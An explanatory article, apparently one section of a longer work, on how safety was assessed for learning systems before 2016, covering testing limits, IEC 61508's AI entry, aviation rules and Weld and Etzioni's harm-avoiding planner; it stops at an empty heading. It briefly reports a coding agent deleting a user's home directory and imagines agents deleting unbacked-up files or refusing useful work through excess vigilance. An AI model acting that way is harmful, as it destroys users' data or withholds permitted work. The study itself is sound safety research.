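# Safety of learning systems before 2016: the engineering and AI work of the 1990s and 2000s

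## What did "safe" mean for a machine in the 1990s, and what did learning change?

Safety engineering tries to keep machines from injuring people or damaging property and the environment. It developed around boilers, railways, chemical plants and aircraft, and came to software late. Nancy Leveson, an MIT engineer who has worked on software and safety for some forty years, writes in a Communications of the ACM column that software hardly ever had direct control of a dangerous process before about 1980. By the early 1990s computers were flying airliners and shutting down reactors, and the people who had to approve them disagreed about what evidence would be enough. In the same years AI researchers began to ask how to keep a program from doing harm when it plans or learns its own actions. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", a June 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and colleagues, set out five research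 problems with which to compare their answers.

### The assessor's vocabulary

If a lift can move while a door is open, that is a *hazard*, a state of the system that can lead to harm, whether or not anyone is in the doorway. *Definitions and Terminology* defines *risk* as the expected value of the severity of harm, which is how bad the harm would be, weighted by its probability. It traces the idea to a 1711 paper by the mathematician Abraham de Moivre. Engineers usually estimate risk by listing hazards and assigning a likelihood and a severity to each. By January 1995 this practice was established enough for NIST (1995), the US standards institute, to publish a study of hazard analysis in the software standards and guidelines of the day.

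A lift's interlock cuts the motor's power whenever a door opens. *Functional safety* is the part of the lift's safety that depends on the interlock and any other control or protective function working correctly. A sharp edge on the door frame is also a safety problem, but it falls outside functional safety. IEC 61508, the general standard on the subject, formally defines the term, and *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety*, from the British engineering institution the IET, paraphrases the definition for managers.

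*Verification* means showing that a system satisfies a stated property, by proof, exhaustive search or test. Here the property might be that no combination of buttons and door positions powers the motor while a door is open. *Certification* is the official decision that the lift may carry passengers. The *safety case* supporting that decision is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the lift is acceptably safe for a given use. The argument has to specify the use because no system is dependable in all respects and under all conditions. The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) starts from that observation and concludes that a claim of dependability must be explicit to be useful.

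### Why a reliable machine can still be unsafe

Leveson has spent much of her career arguing that safety and reliability are different properties rather than degrees of the same one. *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) defines reliability as the probability that something satisfies its specified behavioural requirements over time and under given conditions. It defines safety as the absence of accidents, and an accident as an unplanned and unacceptable loss. Because the definition of reliability doesn't mention loss, a machine can meet every specified requirement and still destroy itself or its surroundings.

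Her clearest case is NASA's Mars Polar Lander. As expected, the landing legs generated spurious signals when they deployed during the descent. The software engineers had instructions to treat such signals as touchdown, so the onboard program shut off the descent engines and the craft fell to the surface. The legs and the software both met their specifications, but the designers had not accounted for how they would interact.

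Even for a whole system, reliability is not the same as safety. A chemical plant can make its product without interruption while leaking toxins. An unreliable system can also be safe, like a lift that stops whenever a sensor reading is doubtful. Sometimes the two properties conflict. A stronger pressure tank bursts less often, but it bursts at a higher pressure and does more damage.

Leveson's remedy is to separate requirements, which come from the system's mission, from constraints, which limit how the mission may be carried out. For the chemical plant, making chemicals is the mission and not poisoning the neighbours is a constraint. Her book is from 2011, but the thinking is older. Littlewood and Strigini, two specialists in software reliability, cited a 1991 paper of hers in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993) when they advised assessors to look specifically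 for dangerous failures, rather than for every departure from nominal behaviour.

In the Communications of the ACM column she goes further, arguing that testing and formal verification can only show that software agrees with its requirements. Of the hundreds of software-related accidents she has examined, none came from a faulty implementation of correct, complete and safe requirements. This is one investigator's count, and almost any logic error can be classed as a missing requirement. Even allowing for that, the finding implies that safety depends mostly on the specification, which learning systems tend to lack.

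### Planners, reinforcement learners and neural networks

A *planner* is a program that searches for a sequence of actions to achieve a given goal. A car's satellite navigation is one example. Engineers supply the map and the rules of the road, the driver supplies a destination, and the program searches for a series of turns that leads there, so nobody has to write out the route.

*Reinforcement learning* means learning by trial and error from a numerical reward. For example, in a program that dispatches the lifts in an office block, the *state* is where the cars are and which buttons are lit. An *action* sends a car up or down, or holds it. The *reward* is a number the program receives after each action, perhaps the negative of the waiting time. The *policy* is the rule for choosing an action in each state. The program tries actions and shifts its policy towards those that bring more reward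 over time.

A *neural network* is a mathematical function with many adjustable weights. Training changes the weights little by little until the function's outputs match a set of examples. A post office might use one to read handwritten postcodes. The categories overlap, since a dispatcher's policy can itself be a neural network.

Each of these machines receives its mission explicitly, as a destination, a reward or a pile of labelled envelopes, but someone has to add Leveson's constraints separately. For example, a reward for short waits includes no penalty for jolting the passengers unless a designer adds one.

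Whether a system keeps learning after it goes into use often matters more to an assessor than which algorithm it uses. The post office would normally train its network, freeze the weights, test the result and install it, after which the same image always gets the same answer. The dispatcher might keep adjusting its policy as tenants move in and out. Learning that continues while a system is in use is called *online learning*. Engineers could also train a dispatcher in a simulator and freeze it, or let a postcode reader keep learning from corrections.

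### What learning takes away

With conventional software, the assessor has a specification, code to check against it, and good reason to expect that the program will not change from one day to the next. Learning undermines all three to different degrees.

Engineers train a network to recognize handwritten digits because nobody can write down what every handwritten 7 looks like. The training examples take the place of a specification, but they are never complete. The summary in the IET's *Artificial intelligence and functional safety* describes AI software as too complex to have detailed requirements it can be verified against, and adds that engineers cannot accurately define the environment a system learns from.

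A neural network also lacks readable code, at least in any useful sense. The program that runs it is short, but an engineer could study every line without finding out which envelopes the network will misread, because its behaviour lies in the weights. As the IET puts it, there is no defined model available for interrogation. A planner's rules are readable, although an assessor can't read in advance all the plans they might produce.

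Only online learning makes a system change its behaviour after approval. If an inspector approves the dispatcher on Monday and it keeps learning, the approval applies only to Monday's policy. A frozen system keeps its behaviour, but its surroundings may change. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a reliability figure always applies to a program in a particular environment, and that in 1993 there was no method for using a figure from one environment to derive one for another. Leveson gives the example of the Ariane 4 rocket's inertial reference software, which was safe in that rocket but led to an explosion when engineers reused it in the Ariane 5.

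An assessor who no longer has a specification or readable code might reasonably test the machine by running it for long enough to see whether anything goes wrong. This works for modest safety targets, but it can't work for the ones that aviation had set.

### How long is long enough?

The best-known target, set for civil airliners, was fewer than one catastrophic failure condition in a billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini note that the official figure left out software faults. Even if airliners met the target, a fleet of a thousand would have about a one in ten chance of at least one such failure over thirty years, and each aircraft carries many critical systems.

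Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, worked at NASA's Langley Research Center on what it would take to demonstrate such figures. They treated failures as arriving at random at a constant rate. If the rate is p per hour, the probability of getting through t hours without a failure is e^(−pt). To claim with 95% confidence that the true rate is below p, the failure-free run has to be so long that a system with rate p would have only a 5% chance of surviving it:

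e^(−pt) = 0.05, which gives t = ln 20 / p ≈ 3/p.

A claim of less than one failure per thousand hours therefore needs about 3,000 hours without a failure, or four months. A claim of less than one per billion hours needs three billion hours, or about 340,000 years. Butler and Finelli instead asked how long a tester would wait to see one failure in a system with a one in a billion chance of failing on a ten-hour mission. The wait is 1.14 million years with one copy on test and 114 years with 10,000 copies.

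Littlewood and Strigini reached the same conclusion by Bayesian reasoning, in which an observer starts with a belief about the failure rate and revises it as evidence comes in. For an observer who starts from ignorance, the chance of surviving a further t hours after t₀ hours without failure is t₀/(t₀ + t). After a thousand hours without failure, the chance of surviving another thousand is therefore one half. For 95% confidence that the failure rate is below p, this observer again needs a failure-free test of length 3/p. A strong prior belief can shorten the test, but the confidence then comes from the belief rather than the test. An observer who wants to conclude that the median time to failure is a million hours, after testing for only a thousand, essentially has to believe it beforehand.

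Both papers consider the obvious ways around this problem. One is to find and fix faults until a statistical model predicts a low enough failure rate. Large faults show up early and small ones late, so each improvement takes longer than the last. For one experimental program, Butler and Finelli calculated that 23 bugs would have to be removed, and that finding the last one alone would take 340,000 years (the match with the figure above is a coincidence).

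Another approach is redundancy, where separately written versions of a program vote on the output. It helps less than it would if the versions' errors were independent, because inputs that are hard for one programmer tend to be hard for others. With independent errors, three versions that each failed once in a million executions would have at least two failing together about three times in a trillion. John Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, and the versions failed together far more often than independence allows.

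Running tests faster than real time helps only with systems that take inputs infrequently. If a machine takes one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, Butler and Finelli's expected test time drops to 1.32 years. A flight controller takes ten or more inputs a second, so tests of that length save it no time. A developer's good record gives limited assurance too. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula, a developer whose ten products have all met their targets still has a one in twelve chance of missing the target on the next.

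In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) still held to their basic message about twenty years later, but denied that they had ever set a fixed numerical limit. They wrote that cheap computing had made very long simulated tests feasible, and that doubts about the test equipment had become the tighter limit. In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, Ashmore (2014) reports that quantification is possible in at least one meaningful case, but does not expect it to be practical in every case. Leveson would drop quantification altogether because, in her experience, nearly every system that had an accident also had a probabilistic assessment showing that the accident would not happen. Littlewood and Strigini reply to such critics that a dispute over which practices give more assurance is already a dispute about probabilities. They seem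 right about that, but their argument does not reduce the amount of testing needed.

All of this arithmetic assumes that the system under test stays the same. Butler and Finelli note in a footnote that a failure rate that varies with time would need even more testing. Littlewood and Strigini consider what happens after a repair. A bad fix can make a program worse without limit, and the only way they see to rule that out is another long run without failure, after which the older evidence counts again. They were writing about repairs by programmers, but online learning makes the same kind of change without a programmer reviewing it. In the worst case, nothing is known about how far an update can alter behaviour, and testing has to start again after each one. A dispatcher that updates itself once a day would then never collect more than 24 hours of evidence on any one policy. By the 3/p rule,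 24 hours without failure supports a claim of less than one failure every eight hours, which is about eight orders of magnitude short of the airliner requirement. Adding copies helps only while they all run the same policy, and copies that learn separately soon diverge.

The worst case is avoidable if someone can show that a property holds through every permitted update, or can make something other than the learner responsible for safety. Littlewood and Strigini favoured the second approach for complex software in general. They recommended putting the safety-critical function in a separate, simple subsystem and requiring less of everything else. British nuclear guidance of the time allowed assessors to assume, at best, one failure in 10,000 demands for safety-critical software, a figure that about 30,000 failure-free test demands would support. In the lift, the interlock can stay fixed while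 the dispatcher learns without restriction. This works only if a simple device can recognise the hazard, and an open door is much easier to detect than damage done during an errand by a machine that has correctly followed its instructions.

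## What did safety standards say about software that learns?

IEC 61508 separates protective devices from the equipment they protect, as in the lift example. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which sets standards for electrical engineering, published the standard's seven parts between 1998 and 2000. They apply to any electrical or programmable system that performs a *safety function*, such as cutting the motor's power when a door opens. They largely exclude a dispatcher, as long as it cannot interfere with the interlock. Ladkin (2008), a specialist in system safety, reports that Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), used the standard to judge whether a safety-critical system had reduced risk "as low as reasonably practicable", as English law requires.

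### Four levels of integrity

Engineers using the standard first work out how much each safety function has to reduce risk, then assign it one of four *safety integrity levels* (SILs), of which SIL 4 is the strictest. Each level sets a band of permitted failure rates. If the function has to act once a year or less, like the emergency shutdown of a chemical plant, the band applies to the probability that it fails when needed. If it has to act more often or continuously, the band applies to dangerous failures per hour.

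The per-demand figures below match those that Pepperl+Fuchs, a maker of industrial sensors, gives its customers. The last column applies the 3/p rule to the least strict end of each hourly band.

| Level | Failures per demand | Dangerous failures per hour | Failure-free running needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 34 years |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 340 years |
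| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 3,400 years |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 34,000 years |

The software part of the first edition, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (1998), sets the lowest failure rates that anyone may claim for a single system at one failure in 100,000 demands and one dangerous failure in a billion hours. The hourly limit is the same as the airliner target.

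Failure-free runs can support some of these claims. Part 7 of the standard, available as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Functional Safety of Electrical/Electronic/Programmable Electronic Safety-Related Systems* (2009), gives 300 as the number of runs needed to claim less than one failure in 100 with 95% confidence, and 690,000 to claim less than one in 100,000 with 99.9% confidence. But a function that works continuously would need decades of failure-free running even at SIL 1, so for software the standard mostly regulates how developers work.

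The standard lists dozens of techniques in two annexes and rates each one at each SIL. The pre-publication text of December 1997, IEC (1997), defines four ratings: highly recommended, recommended, no recommendation either way, and "positively not recommended". Formal proof, for example, has no recommendation at SIL 1, is recommended at SIL 2 and 3, and is highly recommended at SIL 4. The IEC warned that choosing techniques from the lists does not guarantee the required integrity, and that too many factors are involved to give an algorithm for combining them. The assessor therefore has to judge whether following the listed practices achieves a rate of one failure in a hundred million hours.

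### The entry on artificial intelligence

In the 1997 text, item 5 of the table on software architecture is "Artificial intelligence - fault correction". It has no recommendation at SIL 1 and is "not recommended" at SIL 2, 3 and 4. The published part 7 still refers to "negative recommendations" in item 5 of that table.

A developer may still use a technique marked "not recommended", but should give the reasons in the safety plan and get the assessor's agreement. The same obligation applies to a developer who leaves out a highly recommended technique. At SIL 4, using artificial intelligence therefore takes, on paper, the same kind of justification as skipping formal proof.

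According to Part 7, the technique is meant to react to possible hazards "in a very flexible way". Systems based on artificial intelligence would support fault forecasting, fault correction, maintenance and supervision, using rules that developers might derive from the specifications and check against them. The clause cites a 1986 paper on automatic programming and a 1989 textbook on expert systems, which are programs that reason from rules written by people. It does not describe a function learned from data. Expert systems were a common meaning of "artificial intelligence" at the time. In his account of the field's history, Ladkin counts them among the areas where symbolic AI made considerable progress through the 1980s, while interest in neural networks was growing.

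The table gives no reason for the bad rating, but the committee probably disliked that the program works out during operation how to respond to a fault, which makes the response hard to test beforehand. The same is true of the next entry in the table, *dynamic reconfiguration*, in which a system rearranges its own software across whatever hardware still works. It has exactly the same ratings, and these two are the only entries in either annex rated "not recommended" at any level. A note in part 7 also refers to a warning elsewhere that a safety-related system should normally discard faulty data instead of correcting it, because only a predetermined fraction of errors can be corrected properly. That can't be the whole objection, since error-correcting codes themselves are recommended at the lower levels and highly recommended at SIL 4.

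The same table recommends a *safety bag* at SIL 2 to 4. This is an independent computer that monitors the main one and ensures that its actions are safe, though not necessarily correct. Part 7's only reference for the safety bag is a 1980s conference paper called "Using AI Techniques to Improve Software Safety", so the committee does not seem to have objected to artificial intelligence as such.

The entry, as worded, does not apply to a neural network that recognises a hand near a saw blade, because the network isn't correcting a fault. Other clauses would still have been hard to meet. The standard requires developers to verify the correctness of application data and to protect every modifiable parameter against "erroneous, inconsistent or unreasonable values", but a single weight of −0.37 can't be judged correct or unreasonable on its own. The table on modification is even harder to satisfy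 with online learning. After a change to the software, it highly recommends an impact analysis and a fresh verification of the changed module at every SIL, and revalidation of the complete system at SIL 3 and 4. If an assessor counts new weights as a change to the software, these recommendations apply each time the network updates itself, which could be every night.

### How the entry became a near ban

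Later writers mostly dropped the words "fault correction". *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, an early 2018 post on Analog Devices' blog by one of the chipmaker's engineers, summarized the guidance as a recommendation against using AI at any level above SIL 1. *Artificial Intelligence for Safety-Critical Systems*, a 2023 survey by Jon Perez-Cerrolaza and colleagues, says that AI techniques "have not been recommended for use in safety-critical systems", citing the 2010 edition among other sources. *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act on the Sustainability* (2022) goes further and describes critical infrastructure as an industry where AI was "previously forbidden".

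The German occupational safety specialists André Steimers and Thomas Bömer wrote that IEC 61508 contains "no usable information" on AI in functional safety. Their article, *Artificial intelligence in the context of functional safety*, was written for KAN, a German body that represents occupational safety in standards work. Their conclusion is nearly the opposite of the claim that the standard banned learned functions, since a ban would itself have been usable information.

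Steimers and Bömer are closer to the text of the standard. "Forbidden" is wrong on any reading, because the standard allows a justified exception at every level. The broader summaries also apply an entry about expert systems to technology that it doesn't describe. The near-ban reading is less inaccurate as an account of what happened to a developer with a neural network, because any exception depends on reasons that an assessor will accept, and hardly anyone had such reasons for a learned function.

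The broad reading eventually became the rule in the railways. EN 50128, the European standard for railway software, had a line on artificial intelligence for fault correction much like the one in IEC 61508. In its successor, EN 50716 of 2023, the line is called "Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning".

### Aviation and defence

DO-178B, which the American aviation body RTCA published in December 1992, has no entry on artificial intelligence and no list of rated techniques. It sorts software into five levels by the worst effect its failure could have on the aircraft, from A (catastrophic) to E (no effect). The level determines which objectives the developer must meet, with 66 at level A. Meeting them does not justify claiming a particular failure rate, which is consistent with Butler and Finelli's 1993 result.

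Many of the objectives concern *traceability*. Developers write high-level software requirements from the system's requirements, then refine these into low-level requirements that a programmer can turn directly into code. They record the links in both directions, so a reviewer can pick any line of code and find the requirement it implements.

Testers then derive their tests from the requirements and measure *structural coverage*, which is how much of the code those tests exercised. At level C the tests must run every statement. At level B they must also make every decision come out both ways. At level A they must also show that each part of a compound decision can change the outcome by itself. Suppose the software permits reverse thrust only if the aircraft is on the ground and the throttle is idle. Three tests are enough: one with both conditions true, one with only the first false, and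 one with only the second false. Code that no test reaches points to a missing test, a missing requirement, or code that shouldn't be there.

A neural network passes this check almost automatically. A network with ten inputs, twenty units in a middle layer and one output has 241 adjustable numbers, counting the constant added at each unit. The program that runs it needs only a few loops that multiply, add and apply a smooth function. A single test executes every statement, and each loop condition is true while the loop runs and false when it ends, so one test can give full coverage even at level A. If someone replaced all 241 numbers with random ones, coverage would still be complete, although the outputs would be useless.

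Coverage alone would not get the network approved, because the tests have to come from requirements. Engineers can easily trace the loops to a requirement to compute weighted sums, but they can trace an individual weight only to a set of training examples. Coverage also doesn't check the numbers that conventional flight software reads from tables, but an engineer can usually check them one by one, because each has a meaning, such as how far to move a control surface at a given airspeed. The NASA engineers who later flew a learning controller had to find other kinds of evidence.

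Britain's Ministry of Defence issued Defence Standard 00-55 in interim form in 1991 and revised it in 1997. For the most critical software, the standard required a specification in formal notation and formal arguments that the code satisfied it. A function learned from examples has no such specification, so it could not meet these requirements.

### Where industry used neural networks anyway

Neural networks still reached the market. HSE commissioned a survey of their safety-related uses from Paulo Lisboa of Liverpool John Moores University and published it in 2001. He found products already in routine use, including systems for cancer screening and fire detection in office buildings. Some were medical devices that had passed review by the US Food and Drug Administration.

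*Establishing Safety Criteria for Artificial Neural Networks*, by Zeshan Kurd and Tim Kelly, cites the survey as an extensive review. The paper describes the networks' roles as "restricted to advisory", since nobody had produced a convincing safety argument for anything more. Kurd and Kelly later proposed a safety argument of their own.

PAPNET, a 1990s system for checking cervical smears, shows how an advisory role could limit the harm from a network's mistakes. Its network picked out the 128 most suspicious-looking images on a slide, and a human screener examined them. The screener could catch false alarms but not a cancerous cell that the network had left out. American regulators addressed this risk by approving the system for rechecking slides that a person had already passed as normal. If the network missed a cell, the patient was no worse off than without the system, provided the first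 screener hadn't grown careless because a machine would recheck the slide.

HSE scientists later returned to the question in *Understanding How Industry Uses AI in HSE-Regulated Sectors* (Chambers, Anderson and colleagues, 2025), which collects current examples of AI use from HSE staff, along with the controls that companies apply. The topics include computer vision and the loss of workers' skills.

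### The rules in 2026

The main document on the subject is ISO/IEC's technical report *Artificial intelligence* (2024), known as TR 5469, which gives guidance but sets no requirements. According to its problem statement, mature functional safety standards do not currently deal with AI, and some explicitly forbid it.

TR 5469 sorts uses of AI by how directly they affect the safety function. The network that watches for a hand near the saw is at level A1, because it makes safety decisions itself. A network that only helps with diagnosis inside the safety system is at A2. Level B covers AI that engineers use while developing the safety function, and level D covers AI that is completely isolated from it.

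Level C is for AI outside the safety function that can still affect it indirectly, such as by changing how often the function has to act. Such effects limit the advice to keep the interlock fixed and let everything else learn. Suppose a plant's shutdown system fails once in a thousand demands. If a conventional controller triggers it once a year, the expected time between failures is a thousand years. A learning controller that triggers it a hundred times a year would reduce that to ten years, even though the shutdown system itself is unchanged.

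The report also divides the technology into three classes. Engineers can develop and review class I AI under existing safety standards. Class II AI needs additional methods, and no adequate methods are known for class III. Steimers and Bömer objected that a draft of this scheme classified a technology by whether it complies with existing or future standards and ignored its actual features, even though the report was written because those standards failed to address AI. They also pointed out that the usage levels don't reflect how dangerous the whole system is. Both criticisms seem fair. An engineer who wants to know what is hard about a particular network will learn more from the report's later chapters on opaque models, changing environments and the limits of test coverage.

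TR 5469 also warns that online learning undermines verification. Its suggested safeguards include a supervision function that keeps the system within safe limits, and mechanisms that detect problems and switch to an alternative. The supervision function resembles the safety bag of the 1990s.

Binding rules have come more slowly. KAN reported plans to build normative documents on TR 5469, and work on the technical specification ISO/IEC TS 22440 follows that plan. At the time of the article, the ongoing revision of IEC 61508 made no provision for AI. The 61508 Association's guide for assessors, *CASS TOEs for Software Assessment in Relation to IEC 61508-3:2010 (Edition 2)* (2023), still used the standard's second edition, from 2010.

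The April 2026 draft amendment to EN 50716, *Railway Applications*, introduces no new technical requirements. It clarifies that the table containing the AI entry applies to the architecture of software that runs in service, and not directly to support tools, so the entry doesn't prevent a developer from using a language model to draft test cases. National committees had until 26 June 2026 to comment, and publication is planned for April 2027.

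The draft lists four problems with learned functions in service as hard, meaning that nobody can yet be confident of solving them with existing techniques or those in development. Developers have to show that the training data are complete and accurate enough, verify software whose structure they can't analyse, and establish that it has learned the correct function. They also have to deal with adversarial attacks and the lack of causal reasoning.

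### Were the rules too strict?

The best argument for strictness is the amount of testing needed to support a safety claim. Where testing can't support a claim, assessors have to rely on the kinds of evidence that learning takes away. The rail committee still described the problems as unsolved in 2026, after more than a decade of rapid progress in machine learning, which suggests that the earlier caution did not come only from unfamiliarity with the technology.

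But a rule that keeps out a useful protective device also leads to deaths, and nobody investigates the accidents that the device would have prevented. *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act on the Sustainability* makes a related argument about energy and cities. It lists AI systems within the scope of IEC 61508 that might help to meet environmental goals, but it wrongly assumes that the standard had forbidden them. The argument for allowing learning systems is stronger for tasks that no conventional device can do. If nothing else can detect people near a machine, a network that misses one person in twenty still prevents most of the accidents.

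But the rules permit more for that network than either side usually acknowledges. A miss rate of one in twenty falls within the SIL 1 band for functions that seldom have to act, where even the broad reading of the AI entry doesn't recommend against it. By the 3/p rule, about 60 test demands without a miss would support the claim, as long as the tests resemble real use. The entry matters only for claims of less than one failure in a hundred demands. Evidence for such claims is also thin, so the strictness seems about right for industrial machinery. The railway standard is harder to defend if assessors apply its broader entry to modest claims as well.

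Both sides assume that engineers know which hazard they are guarding against. TR 5469, following IEC 61508, defines a safety function in relation to a specific hazardous event, such as a hand reaching the blade. A robot told to clear a room can cause harm in ways no analyst has listed, and engineers then have no specific event to design a safety function for.

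## How can a planning agent follow orders without doing harm?

Weld and Etzioni (1994), in *The First Law of Robotics*, imagined two machines that carry out their orders correctly but do harm. A construction robot is told to fill a pothole. It does, but leaves a steamroller, some lumps of tar and an oil slick in the middle of a busy highway. A *softbot*, or software robot, is told to bring a disk below 90% full, and does so by deleting irreplaceable documents that nobody had copied to tape.

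"The First Law of Robotics (a call to arms)", a paper by two computer scientists at the University of Washington, takes its title from the science fiction writer Isaac Asimov. His First Law forbids a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, to let one come to harm, and it ranks above obedience. The researchers asked four questions. How can harm be defined formally? How can an agent avoid harmful actions without an impractical amount of computation? What should it do when its goal conflicts with avoiding harm? When should it stop people from harming themselves? They worked out answers to the first three for one kind of planner and only sketched an approach to the fourth.

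### Dont-disturb and restore

Weld and Etzioni chose to tell the softbot about harm through constraints, so that its planner could stop at the first plan that achieves the goal and breaks no rule. If they had instead scored every possible state of the disk, the planner might have had to examine every plan to find the one with the best result. They also considered making the agent prove each action harmless in a general logic of time, but that takes too much computation. Engineers could instead build safety into an agent's reflexes, but they would have to redo this for every new goal and for every user with a different idea of harm.

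The stronger of their two constraints is *dont-disturb*. A user who wants to protect files without a backup writes:

dont-disturb(written.to.tape(f) ∨ isa(f, file))

The symbol ∨ means "or" and f stands for any file, so the protected condition is that each file either still exists or has a copy on tape. Call the condition C, the state of the world at the start W₀, and the state after the plan's j-th action Wⱼ. A plan satisfies the constraint if, for every file,

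if C holds in W₀, then C holds in Wⱼ, for every j from 1 to the end of the plan.

Suppose a user asks the softbot to keep a colleague's files private, and one of them is already public. Because the constraint refers to the starting state, the softbot must not expose any more files, but it does not have to hide the one that is already public.

A set of dont-disturb constraints can never contradict itself, because an agent that does nothing leaves every condition as it was and so satisfies them all. A user can even protect both a condition and its opposite, in which case the agent must leave that condition as it was. Ordinary constraints can rule out every plan. Steinmetz et al. (2022), in *Classical Planning with Avoid Conditions*, studied planners with a condition that must be false throughout the plan. If that condition is already true at the start, no plan is valid. For the more general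 constraints that Weld and Etzioni had in mind, no algorithm can always tell whether a set is consistent.

Consistent constraints can still rule out every way of reaching the goal. In that case the softbot should refuse the order, because dont-disturb is for conditions so hazardous that the softbot should never cause them.

Many kinds of mess are less serious. A softbot that searches compressed mail files has to decompress them first, which is fine as long as it compresses them again. The weaker constraint, *restore*, covers such cases:

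if C holds in W₀, then C holds at the end of the plan, or the goal implies that C is false.

If the user asks for a decompressed file, the softbot should leave it decompressed, because a direct order is assumed to outweigh a general wish for tidiness. The formula allows only a mess that the goal itself requires. The softbot should also go ahead when a mess is an unavoidable by-product, and the planning procedure handles that case.

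### The violation test and its four repairs

The planner builds a plan by adding actions that achieve parts of the goal. Before it adds an action, it checks each of the action's effects against each dont-disturb constraint and works out when the effect would break the constraint. For example, the softbot might consider deleting paper.tex to free space. This would break the constraint if the file has no copy on tape, so the test returns "paper.tex is not on tape" as the condition for harm, and the planner has to try one of four repairs.

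- **Disavow.** If the effect was already true at the start, the planner can add the action without further precautions. A temporary file that the softbot created during the job did not exist at the start, so the softbot can delete it again. It can't use this repair for paper.tex.
- **Confront.** Some actions have a harmful effect only under a certain condition, and the planner can make sure that the condition is false when the action runs. A command that empties a folder deletes paper.tex only if the file is in that folder, so the softbot could move it out first. A direct command to delete paper.tex has no such condition.
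- **Evade.** The planner can satisfy the constraint in another way. Since the constraint accepts a copy on tape, the softbot can archive paper.tex and then delete it.
- **Refuse.** If nothing else works, the planner rejects the action and looks for another way to free the space.

The test is fast. It takes time proportional to e × c, where e is the number of elementary statements in the action's effects and c is the number in the constraints. Ten statements in the effects and fifty in the constraints need about 500 comparisons. Disavowing takes time proportional to the size of the starting state, confronting takes time proportional to the size of the condition, and refusing takes constant time. To evade, the planner has to work backwards through the action to find what must be true beforehand.

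Weld and Etzioni found it harder to say how many plans the planner would have to examine. Refusal can speed up the search by removing options, but it can also force the planner to search much deeper or never stop. The test may also reject a safe plan when an action still contains unspecified variables. They believed that avoiding this would take exponential time in the worst case, so their claim to detect potential harm in polynomial time depends on wrongly rejecting some safe plans.

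### Cleaning up afterwards

The planner handles restore constraints in two phases. It first finds a safe plan for the goal, ignoring these constraints. It then runs the same test on each action in the plan, this time against the restore constraints. Wherever an action has upset a condition that held at the start, the planner adds a clean-up goal to restore it. In the mail example, the finished plan decompresses the files, searches them and compresses them again. If the planner runs out of ways to meet a clean-up goal, it drops that goal and tries the next one.

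Cleaning up can make a new mess, so the planner also tests each clean-up action. For example, wiping a kitchen counter may drop crumbs on a clean floor. The planner can then plan to sweep the floor or catch the crumbs as they fall.

The procedure can fail even when a tidy plan exists. Suppose the construction robot could fill the pothole with either of two materials, one of which permanently stains the road. Since it ignores tidiness in the first phase, it may choose the one that stains. In the second phase it cannot remove the stain, so it gives up on that clean-up goal. The planner could reconsider its choice, but it might then have to search through every way of filling the hole.

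Weld and Etzioni did not encounter this problem in the cases they investigated, and gave two reasons. First, most actions in a kitchen or on a computer are reversible, partly because people have made them so with dishwashers and undo commands. Second, they conjectured that a planner can usually achieve clean-up goals in any order without undoing earlier work. If both hold, the extra effort grows only in proportion to the length of the original plan. Roadworks are harder to reverse than file compression, so the pothole robot is probably a harder case than the software examples that support the conjecture.

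### Thrift and vigilance

Some irreversible changes are legitimate. A cook has to break eggs to make an omelette, but shouldn't break more than necessary. Weld and Etzioni considered a constraint called *min-consume*, which would require the agent to use as little of a valuable resource as possible. But a planner can't identify the plan that uses the fewest eggs without comparing it with the others, and Weld and Etzioni had chosen their constraints to avoid this kind of search.

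Asimov's law also covers harm through inaction. A computer that asks whether you really want to delete all your files is already trying to prevent you from harming yourself. Weld and Etzioni's "The First Law of Robotics" calls this *vigilance* and suggests adding a name to each constraint to say whose behaviour it governs. If the name is "self", the agent polices only its own actions, but if it is "Sam", the agent also cleans up after Sam and tries to stop him from breaking a dont-disturb rule.

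They then listed the problems with this proposal. The agent doesn't know what Sam is trying to do, so it may undo something he wanted. It also can't tell when he has finished, and may tidy his desk while he is still working at it. They expected users to find such an agent extremely annoying. An agent without complete information might also turn down useful work and spend all its time checking for dangers that it could prevent.

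### Where the assumptions fail

The method works when the agent starts with complete and correct knowledge, its actions have entirely predictable effects, and nothing changes unless the agent changes it. Weld and Etzioni stated these assumptions and called the need for complete information and a static world the most important open problem.

Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar argue that any model of a complex real setting will inevitably be incomplete. This undermines the violation test, which can only examine effects that someone has written into an action's description. Saisubramanian (2024), in *User-Aligned Assessment of Agent Learning and Operation for Reliable Autonomy*, gives the example of a household robot that cleans the floor well but sprays water on the power sockets. If the description of "mop" mentions only a clean floor, the test will pass the action. She proposes collecting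 feedback from people after the robot goes into use, learning a model of its side effects and planning around them. She limits this to side effects that are not catastrophic, since the robot usually has to cause the damage before anyone can report it.

Even a familiar command can have an effect that the planner didn't expect. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collects 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files. In one, an agent tried to delete a file whose name was a single tilde. The command interpreter reads a bare tilde as the user's home directory, so the agent deleted that instead, a harm that even a perfect test of the intended action would have missed.

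Other people's actions cause a different problem, because dont-disturb always refers back to the starting state. If someone saves a new thesis chapter after the softbot has begun work, the formula, read literally, does not protect it, because the chapter did not exist at the start. If a colleague deletes an old file, the protected condition becomes false, which counts as a violation under the formula even though the softbot did nothing. Neither problem can arise if only the softbot changes the disk.

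The most serious limitation is that someone has to list the harms, even in a static and fully known world. The construction robot will leave its oil slick unless a person has thought to protect the road surface, and the next job will bring hazards that nobody has thought about. Later replies to the paper dealt with other gaps. Diana Gordon considered agents that learn, and David Pynadath and Milind Tambe considered agents that misjudge what their users want.

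### Replacing the list with a penalty

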